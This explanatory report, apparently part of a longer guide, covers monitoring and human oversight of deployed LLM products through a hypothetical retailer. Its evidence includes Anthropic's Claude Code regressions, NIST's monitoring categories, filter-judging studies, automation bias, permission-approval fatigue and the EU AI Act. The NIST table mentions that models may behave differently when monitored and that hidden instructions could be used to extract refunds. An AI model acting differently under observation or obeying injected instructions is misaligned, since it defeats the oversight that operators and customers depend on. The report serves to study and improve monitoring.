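On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long waits made the program look frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter delays for most tasks. Users disliked the tradeoff, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. Unlike in the other failures, the tests had detected the decline in quality, but the company misjudged how much users would mind.

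On March 26, Anthropic changed how the program resumed a session after an hour's break. The program was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so at every turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic fixed it on April 10.

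On April 16, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and generally 100 words in final answers. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One of those tests showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20. The sentence about late parcels that the retailer's product manager wants to add is the same kind of change.

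Users again noticed the problems first. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 saved sessions and found that Claude had shifted from researching problems first to editing code straight away. Anthropic hasn't confirmed all of her claims. Many of its staff used a different build from the one customers had, so they were less likely to run into the same faults.

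Anthropic has since promised to have more staff use the public build and to run a broad set of tests on every change to the system prompt. Changes that could make the model less capable will also go through a waiting period and a gradual release. Anthropic's small initial releases in 2025 did not catch that year's bugs, so the broader tests may matter more than the gradual release.

### What practitioners told NIST

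The problems in these accounts are common ones, judging by NIST AI 800-4, the March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues. They held three workshops in April and May 2025 with experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, and reviewed 87 papers. They sorted what they heard and read into six categories of monitoring. Here is each category applied to the retailer, with one of the difficulties the report lists:

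| Category | Question for the retailer | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the assistant still apply the refund policy correctly? | Few trustworthy right answers to compare with |
| Operational | Are the search, the model and the payment system all working? | Logs scattered across many systems |
| Human factors | Do customers understand the replies? | Little research on how people and AI systems influence each other |
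| Security | Is anybody using hidden instructions to get refunds? | Models may behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Does the assistant follow consumer law? | Complicated rules that keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | What does it do to customers as a whole? | Unsettled measures of benefit to people |

Other difficulties affect all six. Monitoring methods lack trusted standards, and participants were unsure what to measure or how to respond to an alert. Monitoring costs money, and qualified staff are hard to hire. Companies have little incentive to report incidents, so one retailer can't easily learn from another's mistakes.

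Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the papers, which suggests to Rao and colleagues that researchers have neglected the subject. The GPT-4o episode supports this, since the fault was in how the model behaved toward people rather than in its ability to do its tasks.

The report collects opinions and published examples, but it doesn't measure how many companies monitor their systems or how many faults that monitoring catches. Its participants were mostly invited experts or members of NIST's AI Consortium, so small firms with no monitoring may be underrepresented.

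### When nobody may read the conversations

Monitoring can also conflict with privacy. During the 2025 bugs, Anthropic's rules limited when engineers could look at users' conversations, particularly ones users hadn't reported. The rules protected users but kept engineers from examining the replies that had gone wrong.

Some business customers insist on stricter privacy terms, such as OpenAI's Zero Data Retention option, under which the company doesn't keep their prompts or replies after processing them and its staff can't review them. But OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that some serious risks may show up only across several interactions, while the existing safety systems for these customers judge each interaction separately. Those systems could miss, for example, a harmful project split into twenty innocent-looking questions.

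In August, OpenAI previewed a system meant to address this. It looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The data can stay on the customer's computers, or with OpenAI under encryption keys that the customer controls. Anthropic instead keeps data for 30 days, as Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) reports. Investigators can then review the data, but customers have to accept that someone might read it.

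*Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Microsoft team monitors an assistant for office documents without reading what users write. The assistant is part of a suite with hundreds of millions of users. After each session, software inside a protected environment describes the conversation with 21 labels. A language model assigns 17 of them, such as the user's aim and tone, and ordinary code computes the other four, such as language and word count. Only the labels leave the environment. Software then compares their distribution in live traffic with their distribution in the team's test set.

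The comparison gives a score of 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they are no closer than chance. For requests to create Excel files, the team's old handmade test set scored 0.284. A new set, which a language model wrote to match the live labels, scored 0.917. A high score is expected for a set built to match, but the old set's low score shows how poorly it represented real use.

An LLM judge rated the assistant's accuracy at 4.29 out of 5 on the old set and 3.71 on the new one, so the team had probably been overestimating how well the assistant served its typical users. The retailer's tests could also overstate performance if staff wrote them before launch and nobody has compared them with what customers ask now.

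Labels can also help engineers find faults. In a related product that answers questions about spreadsheets, Levit and colleagues found more complaints about questions that depended on formulas or filters, although the difference could have been due to chance. Engineers then discovered that the software had been leaving out some formula and filter information to save space, and they restored it.

But labels cover only what somebody thought to label. A count of topics and tones wouldn't show that the retailer's assistant was quoting last year's return period. Labels can also miss rare cases. When Levit and colleagues had a model write messages from a set of labels and then label them again, it tended to mark less common emotions, such as uncertainty, as "neutral".

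### CorrectGuard

A content filter is harder to monitor, because its operator needs to know whether individual verdicts were right. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tested whether another model could judge those verdicts when people can't read the text. The researchers, also at Microsoft, used 13 public datasets of harmful requests, attacks and ordinary messages. They gave the judging model labelled examples from 12 datasets and tested it on the one left out, doing this for each dataset in turn. This imitates the move from known test data to unfamiliar live traffic.

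They ran three filters on the same data. In the best arrangement for each filter, GPT-5.4 read the text and the filter's verdict, and decided whether the verdict was right:

| Filter | Filter's accuracy | Harmful items missed | GPT-5.4's accuracy in judging the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.58 | 59% | 0.84 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.68 | 46% | 0.79 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.69 | 49% | 0.83 |

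Accepting every verdict would give the same accuracy as the filter itself, and GPT-5.4 beat that baseline by 11 to 26 percentage points. It identified 72% of Granite Guardian's wrong verdicts, and about three-quarters of the verdicts it flagged as wrong were errors.

Much of this gain may come from using a stronger model. Because the filter has only two possible verdicts, reversing each one that GPT-5.4 marked wrong would produce a filter with the accuracy in the last column. A retailer that could afford to run GPT-5.4 on every message might do better to use it as the filter. As a monitor, GPT-5.4 could run on only a sample of messages, or after the customer has left.

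The method also failed on some data. GPT-5.4 improved on Granite Guardian for at most 11 of the 13 datasets, and one of the exceptions was a collection of ordinary, harmless requests, which make up most of the retailer's traffic. For Qwen3Guard, the version with the best average improved on only six datasets.

Smaller models estimated the probability that each of a filter's verdicts was right, but these estimates were poorly calibrated, with a calibration error of about 0.21 at best. An operator therefore can't average them to estimate the filter's accuracy on live traffic. The estimates are more useful for ranking verdicts. With the best ranking for each filter, an operator could accept the highest-ranked 24% to 36% of verdicts with an error rate of no more than 10%, and send the rest to a stronger model.

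The strictest privacy rules bar even a model from reading the text. Faulkner and colleagues tried replacing each message with a fingerprint of 3,072 ones and zeros. To make each fingerprint, software converts the text into a list of numbers that represent its meaning, keeps only whether each number is positive or negative, and adds random errors. With these fingerprints, the outside model improved accuracy by 3 points for gpt-oss-safeguard and 1 point for Granite Guardian, and slightly reduced it for Qwen3Guard. At an error rate of 10%, an operator could accept 14% of the verdicts from gpt-oss-safeguard and under 2% of those from each of the other two filters.

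The retailer may learn more about some faults from records other than its chat logs. If the assistant tells customers they have 30 days to return an item when the limit is 14, the warehouse will reject the returns that arrive late. By counting rejected returns from customers who had recently used the chat, the retailer would discover the mistake several weeks late, but without anyone reading a message.

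## What do human reviewers add, and where do they fail?

Most teams that run LLM products still have people check the output. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams that build AI agents and surveyed other developers in 2025. Among those whose agents were in production or on trial, 74% relied on human verification, 52% on LLM judges and 42% on coded rules. The groups overlap, and 39% used both human verification and an LLM judge.

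Only 31 developers answered this question, so the margin of error on the 74% is about 15 points either way. The sample also leaned towards people in the researchers' professional networks. About half of the surveyed agents served their company's own employees, who can often spot a wrong answer more easily than a retailer's customers, since few customers have read the returns policy.

The interviewed teams that used an LLM judge all used human reviewers as well. The judge gives each reply a confidence score, software sends the low-confidence replies to experts, and people also read a random sample of the rest. The retailer could send staff every reply that its judge grades with less than 80% confidence, plus a random 2% of the others. It needs the random sample because a model can be confidently wrong, as OLMo-2-7B often was when used as a filter.

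### From a score to a fix

Finding a fault doesn't always lead to a repair. van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build LLM products in fields such as healthcare, law and education. Seventeen had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements. One asked colleagues what they would do if the groundedness score was 0.5, and the best answer was "we'll monitor for trends".

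Some feedback describes an overall impression without pointing to a cause. A young Black woman who tried one team's chatbot found it patronising, which the developers hadn't noticed. They accepted the criticism but didn't know whether to change the tone, the length of the replies or the order of the conversation.

A precise score can be just as hard to act on, because any of several components could have caused the errors. Suppose the retailer's assistant gives the wrong return period in 8% of test conversations. The search may have found the wrong page, the model may have misread the right one, or the system prompt may contain an old figure. An engineer can rerun the failed cases with the correct passage pasted in. If the answers are right, the search is probably at fault. If they are still wrong, the engineer can change the prompt, and then the model.

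One participant avoided much of this work by linking every test to a written requirement, so a failure showed which requirement the product had broken. Teams also need to agree on how they will respond to a score before they see it. The same participant described teams that learned of problems late, released the product anyway and never fixed them.

### What people contribute

Software can apply a criterion to a million conversations, but a person has to choose the criteria. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) compared a fully automatic method of writing checks with one in which a person edited the list of criteria and graded 16 outputs. On product descriptions for an online shop, the automatic method wrote nine checks that caught 49% of the bad outputs. The method with human input wrote four checks that caught 73%, with the same rate of false alarms. On summaries of medical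 conversations, both methods caught 33%, though the one with human input again used fewer checks.

Later results also favour criteria written by people. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on grading criteria, describes a test on 1,147 difficult comparisons in which replacing model-written criteria with human-written ones improved judges' accuracy by an average of 27%. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), short examples made human-written criteria work better, but having a model expand the wording reduced agreement between judges and people by 15–20%.

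Human reviewers can notice problems that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's expert testers sensed that something was off with GPT-4o, although no release test measured sycophancy. People can also discover that an apparent fault isn't one. A participant in van der Maden and colleagues' study watched users try a voice assistant that did something only loosely related to their request. The users were delighted by what the engineers called a bug.

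Human reviewers can know context that automated checks lack. A list of banned words works badly for a music catalogue, where lyrics contain swear words and one artist is called Child Abuse. At the retailer, an experienced member of staff may know that a courier's "delivered" scans from Tuesday are unreliable because its depot flooded that day, while the assistant and its judge have only the scans.

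Unlike a judge model, a human reviewer can be held responsible for a decision. Both can give a reason why a retailer refused a refund, but a named person can explain the refusal to a customer or a court, and can change the policy if the explanation is poor. This responsibility means little if the reviewer had no time to read the case or no authority to reverse the decision.

### Criteria that change during grading

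Shankar and colleagues also watched nine practitioners grade a model's output. The model had to pick out well-known people, companies and other entities from tweets and describe each in a sentence. Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of mistake, and five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun but, after seeing more outputs, wanted to accept any output in which most were. Shankar and colleagues call these changes criteria drift.

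Participants also meant different things by the same words. Everyone wanted a rule against hashtags, but one participant didn't want the model to extract "Nike" from "#Nike" at all, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. The software gave both the same check for the "#" character, and its results matched only the second person's grades.

Participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool, and their criteria might have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt this because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found a similar pattern among experts and lay users, who tended to add criteria about formatting and readability after seeing outputs. It is unclear how much these changes reflect a better understanding of quality and how much they are reactions to one particular batch.

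The retailer should therefore have people read some conversations before they write the criteria. One participant in the 2024 study suggested at least 20. If a reviewer decides at the fiftieth conversation that blaming the courier is a fault, somebody has to check the first 49 again. The team should also record which version of the criteria produced each grade. Otherwise, a fall in the assistant's score may only mean that the reviewers have become stricter.

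Practice doesn't necessarily make reviewers more accurate. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated chatbot answers over two rounds became more familiar with the criteria but not clearly better at applying them. They tended to judge credibility by the number of sources an answer cited, without checking that the sources were real or relevant. Some gave good scores to answers they criticized in their comments.

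### When people see the machine's answer first

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured its effect on 410 paid annotators, who marked the themes in excerpts from community discussions about health and local politics. Some worked unaided, and others saw a language model's suggested labels. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

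Annotators chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had picked when they couldn't see its suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they could, depending on how the screen presented them. The suggestions didn't save time, but they made annotators more confident in their answers.

The reviewed labels also made the model look better. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although its answers were the same. The themes were open to interpretation, so some suggestions may have helped reviewers notice things that the unaided annotators had missed. But a team that validated its model against the reviewed labels would largely be comparing the model with its own suggestions.

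Seeing a model's labels in advance also makes agreement between reviewers misleading. Five annotators unanimously chose only 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked unaided, but 38% when the screen highlighted those labels in advance. Staff who validate the retailer's LLM judge should not see its verdicts until they have entered their own.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, used a task with right answers. They showed 2,784 people tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had planted errors of several kinds:

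| Error in the suggested figure | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|
| Mistyped or invented number | 82% |
| Real number from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Number that breaks the rules for what to count | 31% |

The rules were on the screen throughout. A refund approver might similarly notice a $900 refund on a $90 order but miss that the policy excludes opened headphones.

People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no clear difference, perhaps because the bonus was small or the task was hard. People rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right, when they had to type in the correct one. If the retailer's approvers can accept a refund with one click but have to fill in a form to refuse it, they will probably refuse fewer refunds.

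**AI assistance can still help reviewers overall.** *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people who checked court files in cases where the defendant hadn't responded. Unaided, they did worse than the AI assistant on every legal requirement. With its help, they caught most of its mistakes and gained more from its correct advice than they lost from the mistakes they accepted. On most requirements, assisted reviewers did better than the assistant alone.

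These studies used different tasks and tools, so they can't show why some reviewers resisted bad advice better than others. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of automation bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

Changing the form of the AI's advice may help. "Evaluative" AI typically sets out the evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested this approach with people reporting illegal online content, who made better decisions when the AI was wrong but took longer when it was right. The retailer might accept that delay when reviewing a disputed $400 refund, but not when reviewing 24,400 flagged messages.

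### Approving almost everything

People who are asked for approval too often can start giving it out of habit. Claude Code users approve 97% of its requests for permission to run certain commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. However, when Claude Code presents whole plans, users reject 39% of them. They may only want a different approach, but they are evidently reading the plans.

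Anthropic's experiment is more direct evidence. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Either fatigue or growing trust after dozens of harmless requests could explain this decline.

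Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers stopped only six that the classifier had allowed. Using both would have blocked 943, or 89.6%, so for commands like these, a tired human approver adds almost nothing to a good classifier.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the study to support a product change that replaced most permission requests with the classifier. But the result is consistent with Anthropic's figures from live use, where a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission requests.

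The retailer can run a similar test on its refund approvals. Each month, it could plant 50 requests that plainly break the policy, with the payment system set to ignore them, and count how many the approvers refuse. If they refuse only ten, the retailer should send them fewer cases. Code can settle routine refunds, so that the approvers handle only decisions that need judgement and have time to look at the order record.

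### What the review queue costs

The retailer's content filter flags 24,400 messages a month. Reading a whole conversation might take two minutes, but a single message might take one, which is roughly the annotators' pace in both experiments. At one minute per message, reviewing them all would take about 407 hours a month, or two and a half full-time staff. If each hour costs the retailer $30, that is about $12,200 a month. Having two people read every message independently would double the cost, and settling their disagreements would add more.

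The review greatly improves the filter's verdicts, even if the reviewers make mistakes. Suppose they recognise 90% of the harmful messages in the queue and 95% of the harmless ones:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer confirms the flag | 4,050 | 995 | 5,045 |
| Reviewer clears the message | 450 | 18,905 | 19,355 |
| Total | 4,500 | 19,900 | 24,400 |

About 80% of the flags that reviewers confirm are correct, compared with 18% of flags before review. But reviewers also clear 450 harmful messages, nearly as many as the 500 the filter missed.

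Reviewing can also **harm the reviewers**. Because the filter concentrates the worst messages in one queue, each full-time reviewer would read about 1,800 harmful ones a month, or more than 80 every working day. At a shop, most would probably be insults and threats, but some would be about suicide or include disturbing photographs. On social networks, the material can be far worse. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by moderators in the United States who said the work had damaged their mental health. The retailer can blur images by default, rotate staff between queues, let them decline certain categories and pay for counselling. Protecting reviewers is also a reason to automate the plainest cases, even where a person would be slightly more accurate.

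### Random and targeted samples

Reviewing the flagged messages doesn't reveal what the filter missed. The filter passed another 975,600 messages, and 500 of them were harmful. A random sample of 1,000 of the passed messages would take about 17 hours to read, with a 60% chance of containing no harmful ones.

Finding no harmful messages would be weak evidence that the filter works. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the passed messages could still be harmful, which is about 2,900 a month. The filter's recall could then be as low as 61%, although it is actually 90% in this example.

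Targeted sampling concentrates on messages that are more likely to be harmful. Shankar and colleagues' tool, for example, estimates how likely each output is to be bad, and updates these estimates whenever somebody grades another one. The retailer could start with messages that scored just below the filter's threshold. Suppose the 10,000 highest-scoring messages that passed include 200 of the 500 misses:

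| Where the 1,000 messages come from | Messages available | Missed harmful messages among them | Expected number in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| All passed messages | 975,600 | 500 | 0.5 |
| The 10,000 highest-scoring | 10,000 | 200 | 20 |
| The rest | 965,600 | 300 | 0.3 |

For the same 17 hours of reading, the targeted sample finds about 40 times as many misses. The team can use these misses to adjust the threshold or retrain the filter. Other useful targets include messages on which two filters disagree and conversations that ended in a complaint.

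But a team that treated the targeted sample as typical would greatly overestimate how many harmful messages get through, since 2% of the sample is harmful, compared with 0.05% of all messages that passed the filter. The sample also can't reveal the filter's confident mistakes. If the filter gives a threatening Tamil phrase a score near zero, reviewers who read only borderline cases won't see it.

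The retailer therefore needs both kinds of sample. To estimate the total number of misses, it can multiply the harmful share in each sample by the number of messages in the group it came from, and add the results:

total misses ≈ 10,000 × share among the highest-scoring + 965,600 × share among the rest.

The second term will remain uncertain unless people read a great many messages. To find even ten of the 300 misses in that group, reviewers would have to read about 32,000 messages, which would take more than 500 hours.

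### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems. Under Annex III, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A retailer's support assistant probably isn't high-risk, but AI that the retailer used to screen job applicants or decide which customers could have credit probably would be.

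The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the current text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
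- stop the system safely.

The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for companies that use the systems, and requires them to monitor how the systems work and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse evidence about how their systems perform after release.

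None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July. The amendment delayed the duties for the uses listed in Annex III from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, the duties start on August 2, 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

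### Is a nominal reviewer enough?

Suppose the retailer uses AI to rank job applicants, and a manager has to approve each rejection. The manager has completed a training course and has an override button, but gets 400 cases a day and sees the AI's recommendation first. Even with no breaks, an eight-hour day allows only 72 seconds per applicant.

This arrangement has several of the features that Article 14 requires, but it probably doesn't achieve the article's purpose of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The article requires effective oversight but doesn't set a minimum review time per case or a share of errors that a reviewer must catch, so regulators and courts will have to decide how much a company must do.

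The company can test the manager's review by planting applications that the AI has wrongly ranked low, and by comparing the manager's decisions with and without the AI's recommendation. It can also check whether the manager has ever overridden the system, and what happened afterwards. If the manager approves nearly all the planted errors, more training is unlikely to be enough. The company would need to reduce the manager's caseload, have the manager judge each application before seeing the AI's ranking, or stop using the AI to reject people.
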